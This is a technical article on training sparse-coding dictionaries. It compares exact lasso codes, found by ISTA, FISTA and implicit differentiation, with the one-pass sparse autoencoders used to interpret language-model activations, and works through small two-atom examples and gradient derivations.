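# Training dictionaries through exact sparse codes: bilevel optimization compared with amortized encoders

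## Background: dictionaries, sparse codes and two ways to compute them

Dictionary learning is a family of methods for finding a set of directions, called atoms, that can be combined a few at a time to rebuild each vector in a dataset. The atoms are the columns of a matrix D, called the dictionary. A vector's code is the list of coefficients that multiply the atoms to rebuild it. Most of these coefficients are zero, and the atoms with nonzero coefficients make up the support. Neuroscientists and image-processing researchers developed these methods from the 1990s on. Their main recent use is in interpretability, the attempt to work out what a trained neural network computes internally. There the data are activation vectors, the lists of numbers that a layer of the network produces as it processes a text or an image.

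Once the dictionary is fixed, there are two ways to compute a vector's code. The first is to solve an optimization problem for each vector, as precisely as the available compute allows. The second is to train an encoder, a function that predicts the code in a single pass. Researchers who study language models mostly use the second method, with a network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE).

### Superposition

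A layer is hard to interpret neuron by neuron because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

A possible cause is superposition, where a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input, such as being written in Korean. Under this hypothesis, each feature has its own direction, and the activation vector is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by its feature's strength. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually present,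 the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five in a pentagon. The researchers said it was very unclear how far this carries over to real networks.

A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, so if it stores more than n features, some of their directions must overlap. A measurement along one of these directions then also picks up the features that overlap with it, which researchers call interference. The error this causes depends on how the features are read back. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two features, each either 0 or 1, are stored in a single number,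 the first minus the second. Reading +1 as the first feature and −1 as the second fails only when both are present, which is rare if the features are sparse. The best linear readout of the same number leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained, however rare the features are.

The gap widens with more features. Shi and colleagues report that a single linear map can recover every combination of active features only if the layer's width grows nearly as the square of their number. Sparse optimization can do so with a width proportional to that number, up to a logarithmic factor. So if superposition is real, recovering the features depends on how the code is computed as well as on the dictionary.

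### The lasso and its solvers

The most direct request would be for the code with the fewest nonzero entries that still rebuilds x well. That problem is NP-hard in general. The standard substitute penalizes the sum of the absolute coefficients instead of their number:

minimize over z: ½‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Statisticians call this the lasso. The first term measures the reconstruction error, and λ controls how strongly the penalty discourages using atoms. *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (Mairal, Bach and Ponce, 2014) uses a mechanical analogy to explain why the penalty produces exact zeros. An absolute-value penalty pulls each coefficient toward zero with constant force λ, so a coefficient with weak support from the data becomes exactly zero. The pull of a squared penalty weakens as the coefficient shrinks, so it does not bring the coefficient all the way to zero.

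A code z is exact, meaning that no other code has a lower objective value, if and only if it satisfies two conditions. For every atom in the support, the inner product between the atom and the residual x − Dz must equal λ in absolute value and have the same sign as the atom's coefficient. For every other atom, this inner product must be at most λ in absolute value.

When the dictionary is also unknown, the atoms need a limit on their length. Otherwise one could keep doubling every atom and halving every coefficient, which halves the penalty each time without changing the reconstruction. The usual remedy is to require that each atom have length at most 1.

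If the atoms are perpendicular and of length 1, the lasso has a closed-form solution: take the inner product of x with each atom and apply soft-thresholding. This operation moves a number toward zero by a fixed amount τ and sets it to zero if it was smaller than τ:

S_τ(v) = sign(v) · max(|v| − τ, 0)

For overlapping atoms there is no such shortcut, and one iterates. The iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA) starts from z = 0 and repeats

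z ← S_ηλ( z + η Dᵀ(x − Dz) )

where η is a step size. The term x − Dz is the part of the input that the current code has not yet explained, and Dᵀ compares that remainder with every atom. This feedback handles overlap. Once one atom has accounted for some of x, its neighbours see a smaller remainder and their coefficients stop growing. The method lowers the objective at every step provided η is no larger than 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD.

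FISTA speeds up ISTA by adding momentum. It takes each step from a point slightly beyond the latest code, in the direction of the last move. According to Mairal and colleagues, after t steps the objective is within order 1/t of its minimum for ISTA and within order 1/t² for FISTA. In both methods, the set of nonzero coefficients can change until late in the run. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) points out that a coefficient that thresholding has set to zero can become nonzero again at a later step. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) collects the usual citations, Daubechies and colleagues (2004) for ISTA and Beck and Teboulle (2009) for FISTA.

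### The sparse autoencoder as a single step

An SAE computes its code with one layer and rebuilds the input with a linear map:

z = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = Dz + c

Here ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, W and b are the encoder's weights and biases, and c is a constant offset. Training adjusts W, b and c together with D, by gradient descent on the squared reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty on z. W does not have to equal Dᵀ.

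The SAE encoder is closely related to ISTA. If ISTA starts at zero with step size 1 and the coefficients must be nonnegative, its first iterate is ReLU(Dᵀx − λ). Replacing Dᵀ with a free matrix W and −λ with a free bias b gives the SAE encoder. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) derives the SAE this way and extends the argument to other designs. JumpReLU, which keeps coefficients above a threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero, is the same single step with a penalty on the number of nonzero coefficients. TopK, which keeps the k largest coefficients, is the step with a hard limit on that number.

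The derivation uses a step size of 1. When a dictionary has unit-length atoms and more atoms than dimensions, DᵀD always has an eigenvalue above 1, so this step is larger than the guarantee for ISTA allows. Training has to compensate by adjusting W and b.

### Two overlapping atoms

An example with two atoms in the plane is small enough to work by hand. Let the atoms be d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8), which have length 1 and inner product 0.6. Let the input be x = (1, 0.5) and λ = 0.1.

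Both atoms have inner product 1 with x. The exact code is (0.5625, 0.5625), which reconstructs (0.9, 0.45). The remainder is (0.1, 0.05), and its inner product with either atom is 0.1, so the code meets the condition for a lasso solution. The reconstruction falls slightly short of x because the penalty shrinks every active coefficient.

A one-pass encoder with tied weights, ReLU(Dᵀx − λ), gives the code (0.9, 0.9), which reconstructs x as (1.44, 0.72), 44 percent too large in each coordinate. Each coefficient would be right if its atom were the only one, but the atoms overlap, so the reconstruction includes their shared direction twice. The lasso objective is 0.301 for this code and 0.119 for the exact one.

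Multiplying the weights and the threshold by 0.625, the largest step size that ISTA allows here, changes the one-pass code to (0.5625, 0.5625), which is exact for this input. But the rescaled encoder does badly on the input (1, 0), which needs only the first atom.

| Method | Code for (1, 0.5) | Rebuilds | Code for (1, 0) | Rebuilds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact lasso solution | (0.5625, 0.5625) | (0.9, 0.45) | (0.9, 0) | (0.9, 0) |
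| One pass, tied weights | (0.9, 0.9) | (1.44, 0.72) | (0.9, 0.5) | (1.2, 0.4) |
| One pass, rescaled by 0.625 | (0.5625, 0.5625) | (0.9, 0.45) | (0.5625, 0.3125) | (0.75, 0.25) |

When ISTA starts from zero on (1, 0) with that step size, its first step gives the same wrong code, (0.5625, 0.3125). Later steps correct it. The second coefficient falls to 0.219, then 0.148, and reaches exactly zero at the eighth step, while the first rises toward 0.9.

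A trained encoder can adjust more than a single scale factor, and with only two atoms it can approximate the exact codes well. When both atoms are active, the exact first coefficient is x₁ − 0.75x₂ − 0.0625 and the second is 1.25x₂ − 0.0625. One row of encoder weights can compute each formula. On (1, 0) these two rows give (0.9375, 0), close to the exact (0.9, 0).

This workaround fails if we add a third atom, d₃ = (0.6, −0.8). When d₁ is active with d₃, its exact coefficient is x₁ + 0.75x₂ − 0.0625, where x₂ has the opposite sign from when d₁ is active with d₂. When d₁ is active alone, its coefficient is x₁ − 0.1. A one-layer encoder has one row of weights and one bias for d₁, and the ReLU can only switch the result off, so no choice of weights and bias matches all three formulas. The right correction for overlap depends on which other atoms are active, and a dictionary with thousands of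 atoms has an enormous number of possible supports. Proof and experiment are needed to determine how large the resulting error must be, and on what kind of data. Real features may co-occur in few enough patterns that a trained encoder gets most of them nearly right.

### From image patches to language models

Overcomplete dictionary learning, which uses more atoms than dimensions, goes back to Olshausen and Field's 1996 work in neuroscience. They learned a dictionary from small patches of natural photographs, whereas earlier signal processing had relied on fixed, hand-designed dictionaries such as wavelets. Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, note that Olshausen and Field meant their proposal as a biologically plausible account of how the early visual cortex represents images. Tibshirani also published the lasso in 1996, for choosing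 variables in regression.

The problems of that period were small by today's standards. Mairal and colleagues describe a typical setting as 256 atoms and somewhat more than 100,000 training patches of 10 by 10 pixels. Around 2010, Mairal and other collaborators developed online dictionary learning, which updates the dictionary from a few samples at a time, so it can handle much larger datasets. It still solves a sparse coding problem for each sample.

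Fast encoders appeared at the same time. In 2010, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues trained a one-layer network to predict lasso codes fast enough for real-time use. Gregor and LeCun pointed out the same year that such a network computes each coefficient independently, so it cannot account for correlation between atoms, the problem in the three-atom example. They proposed LISTA, which runs a small fixed number of ISTA-like steps with trained weights. It takes more computation than a single pass but approximates the exact code better. An SAE can be seen as a one-step LISTA network trained to reconstruct its input rather than to match known codes.

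The one-step version returned with work on language models. In September 2023 *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported that SAE features were easier to interpret than those from comparable methods, as judged by automatically generated explanations, and that training the SAEs took a tiny fraction of the compute used to train the original models. A few weeks later Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 atoms on a layer of 512 neurons, using 8 billion activation vectors. They chose SAEs after trying several classical dictionary learning methods, partly because SAEs could be scaled up. Much larger dictionaries soon followed. The survey by Shi and colleagues lists one of 16 million atoms for GPT-4 and one of 34 million for Claude 3 Sonnet, though only about 12 million of the latter were ever active.

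### The inner and the outer problem

Both approaches fit one scheme, with one minimization inside another:

minimize over D: the average over x of L(x, D), where L(x, D) = min over z of ½‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The inner problem finds the code for one input with the dictionary D fixed. The outer problem chooses D, given the codes from the inner problem. The inner problem is convex, so a solver can reach its minimum. The combined problem over D and the codes is not convex, and in general no method is guaranteed to find the best dictionary.

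An SAE keeps the outer objective but replaces the inner minimization with the output of its encoder. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) defines SAEs this way, as amortized sparse inference, in which training produces one function that is then used for every input. The amortization gap is how much worse the encoder's code is than the best code for the same dictionary. In the two-atom example with tied weights, it is the difference between 0.301 and 0.119.

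An exact solver can enter this scheme at different points, and the choice affects what an experiment can establish. A researcher can train an ordinary SAE, keep its dictionary and swap in a solver only at test time. This improves the codes, but the atoms remain those learned with the encoder. A researcher can also use exact codes throughout training, holding them fixed during each dictionary update. The most demanding option is bilevel optimization, which differentiates through the exact code so that the update accounts for how the code changes with the dictionary. This matters when the outer objective differs from the inner one, for instance when the codes feed a classifier and the outer objective is the classifier's error.

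Whether training through exact sparse codes is worthwhile depends on compute, stability and faithfulness. For each of billions of inputs, an SAE encoder needs one matrix multiplication, while ISTA needs about two per step and may need many steps. Mairal and colleagues warn that learned atoms are often strongly correlated, so the lasso code may not be unique. A method is a poor basis for claims about a network if its codes change sharply after a tiny change in the dictionary, or if its atoms differ between training runs.

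Faithfulness is the hardest to define, because researchers mean several things by it. Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on a six-level scale. Near the bottom is the claim that one can read the feature's value from the activations. Higher up are the claims that the method has found the network's own direction for the feature, that the network still behaves normally when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and that changing the feature changes the behaviour through the expected pathway. At the top is the claim that an account in terms of features predicts the results of interventions it was not fitted to. A lower lasso objective means that the code is better for the given dictionary, but it doesn't guarantee any of these claims or show whether the network uses the features in that code.

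## The mathematics of differentiating a lasso solution

Bilevel training requires computing how an exact code changes when the dictionary changes. Once the solver has finished, we know which atoms the code uses and with which signs. Given these, the code is the solution of a small system of linear equations, and we can easily differentiate that solution. This mostly removes two difficulties: a solver such as ISTA produces a sequence of approximations rather than a formula, and the absolute-value penalty has no derivative at zero.

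### The code on a fixed support

Mairal, Bach and Ponce (2010), in *Task-Driven Dictionary Learning*, worked this out for the elastic net, which adds a squared penalty to the lasso:

minimize over z: ½‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁ + (λ₂/2)‖z‖²

With λ₂ = 0 this is the lasso again. Let Λ be the support of the exact code, D_Λ the matrix of active atoms, z_Λ their coefficients and s the vector of their signs. For the active atoms, the optimality condition is

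D_Λᵀ(x − D_Λz_Λ) − λ₂z_Λ = λs

Solving for the coefficients gives

z_Λ = M⁻¹(D_Λᵀx − λs), where M = D_ΛᵀD_Λ + λ₂I

This formula is useful only after a solver has found the code, because Λ and s are unknown until then. If every active coefficient is nonzero and every inactive atom's inner product with the residual is strictly below λ in absolute value, a small enough change in D leaves Λ and s unchanged, so the formula still holds for the new dictionary.

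To differentiate it, write the equation as Mz_Λ = D_Λᵀx − λs and change D by a small matrix E. Both sides change, and collecting the first-order terms gives the change in the code:

dz_Λ = M⁻¹(E_Λᵀr − D_ΛᵀEz), where r = x − Dz

The inactive coefficients stay at zero. The term E_Λᵀr appears because the altered atoms have new inner products with the residual. The term D_ΛᵀEz appears because the old coefficients now produce a slightly different reconstruction, which the new coefficients have to correct. Multiplying by M⁻¹ distributes the correction among overlapping atoms. *Understanding Approximate and Unrolled Dictionary Learning for Pattern Recovery* (Malézieux, Moreau and Kowalski, 2021) gives the same Jacobian (the matrix of all these derivatives) for the lasso, one row of D at a time.

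### From the Jacobian to the gradient

Now let ℓ(z) be an outer loss that depends on the code, such as the error of a classifier that takes z as its input. One could compute the whole Jacobian and multiply it by the gradient of ℓ. For 50 active atoms in 1,000 dimensions, that table has 2.5 million entries for a single input. It is much cheaper to apply M⁻¹ to the gradient of ℓ first. Define a vector β by

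β_Λ = M⁻¹∇_Λℓ(z), with β = 0 off the support

The change in the loss is then βᵀEᵀr − βᵀDᵀEz, and reading off what multiplies each entry of E gives the gradient that Mairal and colleagues derived:

∇_D ℓ = −Dβzᵀ + (x − Dz)βᵀ

So each input requires computing one exact code, solving one linear system as large as the code's support, and forming two outer products. Mairal and colleagues found the codes with LARS, an algorithm that follows the lasso solution as λ decreases. LARS also produces a factorization of M, so computing β takes little extra work. After each gradient step, they projected the dictionary back onto the allowed set by shortening any atom longer than 1.

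The gradient with respect to the input x is Dβ, with the same β. A sparse coding step can therefore be used inside a larger model and pass gradients back to whatever produced x. Mairal and colleagues used this to train a linear transformation of the data together with the dictionary. If the coefficients must be nonnegative, as in an SAE, the formulas stay the same with every sign in s equal to +1.

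### The two atoms again

The earlier example had atoms d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8), input (1, 0.5), and λ = 0.1. The exact code was (0.5625, 0.5625), and the residual was (0.1, 0.05). We now use the outer loss ½(z₁ − 1)², as if we knew the first feature had strength 1 in this input, and set λ₂ = 0.

The matrix M has ones on the diagonal and 0.6 off it. Its inverse has 1.5625 on the diagonal and −0.9375 off it. The gradient of the loss with respect to the code is (−0.4375, 0), so β ≈ (−0.684, 0.410). The loss does not involve z₂ at all, but β₂ is not zero, because the two atoms compete to explain the same part of x. Putting β into the formula gives the gradient for the dictionary:

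| | d₁ | d₂ |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | 0.178 | 0.287 |
| Second coordinate | −0.219 | −0.164 |

Gradient descent steps opposite to these derivatives, turning d₁ toward x and d₂ away from it, so d₁ accounts for more of x and z₁ rises toward 1.

We can check the top left entry numerically. If we raise the first coordinate of d₁ from 1 to 1.001 and solve the lasso again, the coefficient z₁ falls from 0.5625 to 0.562094, and the loss rises from 0.0957031 to 0.0958808. Dividing the increase of 0.0001777 by 0.001 gives 0.1777, which matches the formula.

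The loss ½(z₁ − 1)² depends on D only through the code, so if we had held the code fixed while differentiating, the gradient would have been zero.

### Inputs at which the support changes

The derivation assumed that a small change in D leaves the support unchanged, which is false for some inputs. For example, with the same two atoms and inputs of the form (1, x₂), only d₁ is active while x₂ is between −0.2 and 0.05, and z₁ stays at 0.9. Just above 0.05, d₂ also becomes active and z₁ falls by 0.75 per unit increase in x₂. The code is continuous at x₂ = 0.05 but has a kink there, and the gradient formula gives different results with and without d₂ in the support.

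Bradley and Bagnell had avoided such kinks by replacing the penalty with a smooth approximation. That makes the code differentiable everywhere, but its small coefficients are no longer exactly zero. Mairal and colleagues kept the true penalty and proved that the kinks do not matter on average. Their Proposition 1 concerns the expected outer loss over the whole data distribution. It requires

- λ₂ greater than zero;
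- data with a continuous probability density on a bounded region (if the labels are discrete, this must hold for the inputs with each label);
- an outer loss that is twice continuously differentiable.

Under these conditions the expected loss is differentiable in D, and its gradient is the average of −Dβzᵀ + (x − Dz)βᵀ over the data.

The proof starts from the fact that λ₂ makes the inner problem strongly convex, which means the code changes by at most a constant times the change in D, even at kinks. An input is safe with margin ε if its active coefficients are at least ε in absolute value and its inactive atoms are at least ε below the threshold for entering the code. For a safe input, the support and signs stay fixed under any change in D smaller than some constant times ε, so the explicit formula applies. Because the data have a density, the probability of an unsafe input is at most of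 order ε.

If we change D by an amount of size e and choose ε proportional to e, the unsafe inputs have probability of order e, and the loss on each changes by an amount of order e. Together they contribute a term of order e², which is negligible next to the first-order change that defines a derivative.

The proposition depends on the data having a density. If one percent of the data were copies of a single vector, and that vector lay exactly on a kink, the expected loss would have a kink too. A finite training set also puts positive probability on individual vectors, so strictly speaking the proposition does not cover the average loss over a training set. This matters little in practice, since only a negligible set of dictionaries puts any given input exactly on a kink. The proposition also doesn't guarantee that training converges. Mairal and colleagues point out that the usual convergence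 proof for stochastic gradient descent on non-convex problems requires a smoother loss than theirs.

The paper's experiments often violated its own first condition by setting λ₂ to zero, and most of them still gave satisfactory results. In the compressed sensing experiment, however, training converged only with a small positive λ₂.

### When the gradient needs no Jacobian

Most dictionary learning has no labels. The outer loss is the average of L(x, D), the minimum value of the inner objective, and the derivative of the code then drops out altogether. When D changes, L changes in two ways, directly and through the code. The effect through the code is the slope of the inner objective with respect to z, multiplied by the change in z. For active coefficients this slope is zero, because the code is a minimum. For inactive ones the change is zero. Only the direct effect remains:

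∇_D L = −(x − Dz)zᵀ

This is a case of Danskin's theorem, a general result from 1967 about functions defined as a maximum or minimum. Malézieux and colleagues note that it applies to the lasso despite the corner in the penalty, as long as the code is unique. The implicit formula gives the same result, because the gradient of the inner objective is zero on the support and so β = 0. For the two atoms, both entries in the first row of the gradient of L are −0.056, and both in the second row are −0.028. Solving again with the first coordinate of d₁ at 1.001 lowers L by 0.0000562, close to what the gradient predicts.

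On the ordinary penalized objective, computing exact codes and holding them fixed during the dictionary update already gives the exact bilevel gradient, so differentiating through the code adds nothing. (With approximate codes, the fixed-code and bilevel gradients differ.) An experiment that compares exact codes with an SAE on this objective therefore tests the effect of exact codes, not the effect of implicit differentiation.

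Implicit differentiation matters for other outer losses, such as the classifier's error mentioned earlier. Two further examples are the loss of a language model after the reconstruction Dz has replaced one of its activation vectors, and plain reconstruction error with the penalty left out. In both, the loss depends on the reconstruction. Let v be the gradient of the loss with respect to the reconstruction. Holding the code fixed gives the dictionary gradient vzᵀ. Adding the implicit terms, with λ₂ = 0, gives

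∇_D = (I − P)vzᵀ + rβᵀ

where P projects onto the space spanned by the active atoms. The implicit terms cancel the part of vzᵀ that lies in that space. This makes sense, because moving an active atom within the span of the active atoms does not change what they can rebuild together. The coefficients readjust and undo most of the apparent gain. What survives is the search for directions that the active atoms do not yet cover, plus a correction rβᵀ for the shrinkage that the penalty causes.

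The difference can be large. Suppose the outer loss in the two-atom example is ½‖x − Dz‖², without the penalty. With the code held fixed, its gradient equals the gradient of L, which is −0.056 in the first row. In the full gradient, the first term vanishes because the two atoms span the plane, and β = (−0.0625, −0.0625) leaves only −0.00625 in the first row, a ninth as much. Lengthening the atoms would mostly reduce the penalty and hardly improve the reconstruction.

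Berk, Brugiapaglia and Hoheisel (2022) proved in *LASSO reloaded* that the minimum value L is differentiable in x and λ wherever λ is positive, even at inputs where the code has a kink or is not unique. Its derivative in x is the residual, and its derivative in λ is the sum of the absolute coefficients. Some bilevel methods use this smoothness to avoid differentiating the code. *Sparse Experimental Design for Nonsmooth Estimators via Bilevel Optimization* (2026), for example, treats the code as a free variable and penalizes the gap between its objective value and L, so it needs only the gradient of L.

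### Nearly dependent atoms

The implicit gradient can become very large when active atoms are nearly parallel, because it depends on M⁻¹. If two active atoms have length 1 and an inner product of 0.99, and λ₂ = 0, the eigenvalues of M are 1.99 and 0.01. An outer-loss gradient of (1, 1) then gives a β of about (0.5, 0.5), while a gradient of (1, −1) gives (100, −100).

This happens because x determines the sum of the two coefficients well but their difference badly. A loss that depends only on the sum avoids the problem. If the loss treats the two atoms as different features, as one would want in interpretability, its gradient can change sharply when either atom changes slightly. The two terms of the gradient grow by different amounts. In Dβ, the two large entries of β multiply nearly equal atoms and largely cancel, which leaves an amplification of about 10. The full factor of 100 appears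 only in (x − Dz)βᵀ, where it multiplies the residual, which is often small.

The code's sensitivity to λ has the same cause. Berk and colleagues bound it by √k/σ², where k is the number of active atoms and σ is the smallest singular value of D_Λ. For this pair the bound is about 141. The code changes at that rate if the two coefficients have opposite signs, but at a rate of only 0.71 if they have the same sign.

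How often this occurs depends on the data. For both atoms to be active with positive coefficients, their inner products with x, each reduced by λ, must agree to within about one percent. Otherwise only one of them is active. So with nonnegative codes, an isolated pair of near-duplicates will seldom make M nearly singular. But a group of active atoms can also do so if they are almost linearly dependent, even when no two are close, and this becomes more likely as supports grow.

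A positive λ₂ limits the amplification, since it keeps every eigenvalue of M at or above λ₂. In the example, λ₂ = 0.01 reduces the amplification from 100 to 50, and λ₂ = 0.1 reduces it to about 9. But a positive λ₂ also adds shrinkage. With λ₂ = 0.1, the well-determined sum of the coefficients is about 5 percent smaller.

### Atoms that receive no gradient

If atom j is inactive for an input, z_j and β_j are both zero, so column j of the gradient is zero and the input has no influence on that atom. A large error can therefore go uncorrected. For example, in the two-atom dictionary, the input (1, 0) has the exact code (0.9, 0). If the outer loss is ½(z₂ − 1)², its value is 0.5, but its gradient is zero for both atoms. This gradient is correct because no small change to either atom would make d₂ active.

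Inactive atoms get no gradient through an SAE's ReLU either, so switching to exact codes doesn't fix atoms that never activate. An atom learns only from inputs whose codes use it, and an unused atom can become active again only if the other atoms change enough for it to help reconstruct some input. This is a reason to start from a reasonable dictionary. Mairal and colleagues first trained theirs without labels, on the ordinary objective, and then switched to the supervised loss, because their method can give poor results from a bad starting point, as is common with non-convex problems.

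### Differentiating with respect to λ

The outer variable can be the penalty weight λ instead of the dictionary. *Implicit differentiation of Lasso-type models for hyperparameter optimization* (Bertrand, Klopfenstein and colleagues, 2020) fits a lasso on training data and chooses λ to minimize the error on separate validation data. The usual method is to try a grid of values, which works for one penalty weight, but the number of combinations to try grows exponentially with the number of weights.

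Differentiating the formula for z_Λ shows that the derivative of the code with respect to λ is −M⁻¹s on the support and zero elsewhere. In the two-atom example it is −0.625 for both coefficients, so the derivative of ½(z₁ − 1)² is 0.273 and gradient descent would lower λ. Because −M⁻¹s does not depend on the values of the coefficients, it is exact once the solver has found the right support and signs, even if the coefficients are still inaccurate. The derivative with respect to the dictionary contains both z and the residual, so errors in the coefficients do affect it. *Autotune* (2025), a study of faster ways to choose λ, restates the two conditions behind the formula: the support must stay the same for small changes in λ, and D_ΛᵀD_Λ must be invertible.

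Bertrand and colleagues also avoided solving a linear system with M, because doing so can be slow in practice. Their algorithm first runs any lasso solver to the end. It then computes the derivative by differentiating the solver's steps, using repeated fast updates to one active coefficient at a time. If the solver has found the support, the error shrinks by a constant factor with each pass. On a dataset of newsgroup texts, M was so ill-conditioned that the standard iterative method for linear systems converged very slowly, and choosing λ by ordinary implicit differentiation took longer than grid search. Their algorithm did not have this problem. On simulated data, it could also tune a separate penalty weight for each of up to 10,000 coefficients in about the time it needed for a single λ.

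The same blind spot creates a flat region when λ is so large that every coefficient is zero. The derivative is then zero, and gradient descent cannot move from there. Bertrand and colleagues began at a tenth of the smallest λ that makes every coefficient zero. Training λ on the penalized objective L itself would also make no sense, because the derivative of L with respect to λ is the sum of absolute coefficients. This sum is never negative, so the minimum is always at λ = 0. Learning λ therefore requires a different outer loss, which in turn requires the implicit gradient.

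### Software that derives the gradient

Each new penalty or constraint would seem to need its own derivation. Blondel, Berthet and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient and Modular Implicit Differentiation*, automated this step. The user supplies a solver and, separately, a function that describes what it means to be a solution. For the lasso, one ISTA step can serve as this function, because the exact code is the point that the step leaves unchanged:

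z = S_ηλ(z + ηDᵀ(x − Dz))

The software differentiates both sides and solves the resulting linear equation for the derivative of z. It is easy to see that this recovers the earlier result. Soft-thresholding has derivative 1 for active coefficients and 0 for inactive ones. The inactive coefficients therefore get a zero derivative, and for the active ones the equation reduces to

D_ΛᵀD_Λ dz_Λ = E_Λᵀr − D_ΛᵀEz

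The step size η cancels. This is the formula for dz_Λ with λ₂ = 0.

The solver can be anything, including code that automatic differentiation cannot handle, because the software uses only the solver's output. In one experiment, Blondel and colleagues found the solution by coordinate descent and differentiated it using the fixed-point equation of a different algorithm. The software does not need to store the matrix of the linear equation, only to multiply vectors by it, and one solve per input yields the gradients for all outer variables. Blondel and colleagues also proved that when the solution is approximate, the error in the derivative is at most proportional to the error in the solution, provided that the linear equation is well-conditioned. In one demonstration, they trained a dictionary to predict breast cancer survival without having to derive β by hand.

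The theory behind the software assumes that the fixed-point equation is differentiable near the solution and that the linear equation has a unique solution. Blondel and colleagues report no trouble in practice when the first assumption fails at isolated points. If the matrix in the linear equation is not invertible, a common workaround is to take a least-squares solution, but the program then returns a number whether or not a derivative exists.

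### Non-unique codes and generalized derivatives

The lasso can have more than one solution. If two atoms are identical, any way of dividing a positive coefficient between them gives the same objective value. *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (Ryan Tibshirani, 2012) gives an example with ten atoms in five dimensions. One algorithm returned an exact code that used atoms 1 to 4, and another returned an exact code that used only atoms 1 to 3. Anyone interpreting the support would have reached a different conclusion about whether atom 4 mattered, depending on the algorithm.

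Tibshirani shows that all solutions for a given input have the same reconstruction and the same sum of absolute coefficients, and that no atom has a positive coefficient in one solution and a negative coefficient in another. He also shows that if the entries of the dictionary are drawn from a continuous probability distribution, the code is unique with probability one for every input and every positive λ, however many atoms there are.

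This gives limited reassurance for training, because training can pull atoms together, and a dictionary that only just has unique codes suffers from the ill-conditioning described above. Berk and colleagues show with a counterexample that uniqueness at one input does not guarantee uniqueness nearby. They prove that the code is differentiable under the stricter condition that the active atoms are linearly independent and every inactive atom is strictly below the threshold. A positive λ₂ always makes the code unique, but it also gives identical atoms equal coefficients. These atoms then get equal gradients on the ordinary objective, so gradient descent can never separate them.

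For the remaining case, codes that are unique but sit on a kink, Bolte, Le and colleagues (2021) replaced the single derivative with a set of derivatives in *Nonsmooth Implicit Differentiation for Machine Learning and Optimization*. At the input (1, 0.05), where d₂ is just about to enter the code, the code's rate of change with respect to λ is (−1, 0) if λ is raised, which keeps d₂ out, and (−0.625, −0.625) if λ is lowered, which brings d₂ in. Their set contains both rates and everything on the line segment between them. The formula of Bertrand and colleagues, which uses only the support, always gives (−1, 0) here.

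Bolte and colleagues proved that any choice from such sets obeys the chain rule along almost every part of a smooth path, so backpropagation can use it as if it were an ordinary derivative. They also proved that if stochastic gradient descent uses suitably shrinking steps and its iterates stay bounded, then for almost every starting point the loss converges and every limit point is critical in a generalized sense, meaning that some weighted average of the gradients around it is zero. This result holds for finite training sets, which Proposition 1 of Mairal and colleagues does not cover. Bolte and colleagues differentiate the lasso solution only with respect to λ, but their general theorem also covers differentiation with respect to the dictionary D, since the ISTA equation is piecewise polynomial in D and z. The theorem does not include the limit on the length of the atoms.

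All of this requires the linear equation to be solvable for every choice in the set. For the lasso, the atoms that have reached the threshold λ must be linearly independent, including any whose coefficients are still zero. Bolte and colleagues ran two experiments, on problems other than the lasso, in which invertibility fails. In the first, the inner solution jumped from one corner of a rectangle to another as the outer variables crossed a line. Gradient descent with standard software ended up cycling forever through noncritical points, even after small changes to the problem and the starting point. In the second, the outer loss was a simple quadratic, but they wrote the inner problem with a fourth power, which makes the matrix singular at the solution. The path of gradient ascent then resembled the Lorenz attractor, a well-known example of chaos. With λ₂ above zero, the elastic net's matrix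 is invertible for every dictionary and every input, so neither failure can arise from an exactly solved code.

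## Gradients from approximate inner solutions: alternating minimization, unrolling and other bilevel methods

The formulas so far assume an exact code. A real solver stops after N steps and returns a code z_N that is only close to the exact code z*, so the dictionary gradient has an error too. The size of this error depends on N and on how one computes the gradient.

### Four gradient estimators

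The four common methods all run N steps of ISTA or FISTA on the input with the current dictionary D, estimate a gradient, move D a small step against it, and shorten any atom longer than 1. They differ in how they estimate the gradient.

Alternating minimization treats z_N as a constant. On the ordinary objective it uses the analytic gradient

g = −(x − Dz_N)z_Nᵀ

which is the formula from Danskin's theorem with z_N in place of the exact code. It needs only the last code.

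Unrolling treats the N steps as layers of a network and backpropagates through them. Let G start as the gradient of the outer loss with the code held fixed, and let a start as the gradient of the outer loss with respect to z_N. For ISTA, backpropagation then repeats three operations for n = N − 1 down to 0:

1. Set to zero each entry of a whose coefficient in z_{n+1} is zero.
2. Add η[(x − Dz_n)aᵀ − Daz_nᵀ] to G.
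3. Replace a with a − ηDᵀDa.

When the loop ends, G is the exact derivative of the outer loss at z_N, including the effect of D on every step. Automatic differentiation software runs this loop without extra derivation, but it has to keep all N codes in memory.

Truncated backpropagation stops the backward loop after K steps, so it stores only the last K codes and ignores how earlier steps depended on D. *One-step differentiation of iterative algorithms* (2023) studies the case K = 1, also known as Jacobian-free backpropagation. One step is enough for a solver that converges very fast, such as Newton's method, but ISTA converges much more slowly.

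The implicit method takes the support Λ of z_N, solves Mβ_Λ = a_Λ, and adds (x − Dz_N)βᵀ − Dβz_Nᵀ to the fixed-code gradient. This is the same formula as the exact implicit gradient, evaluated at the inexact code z_N.

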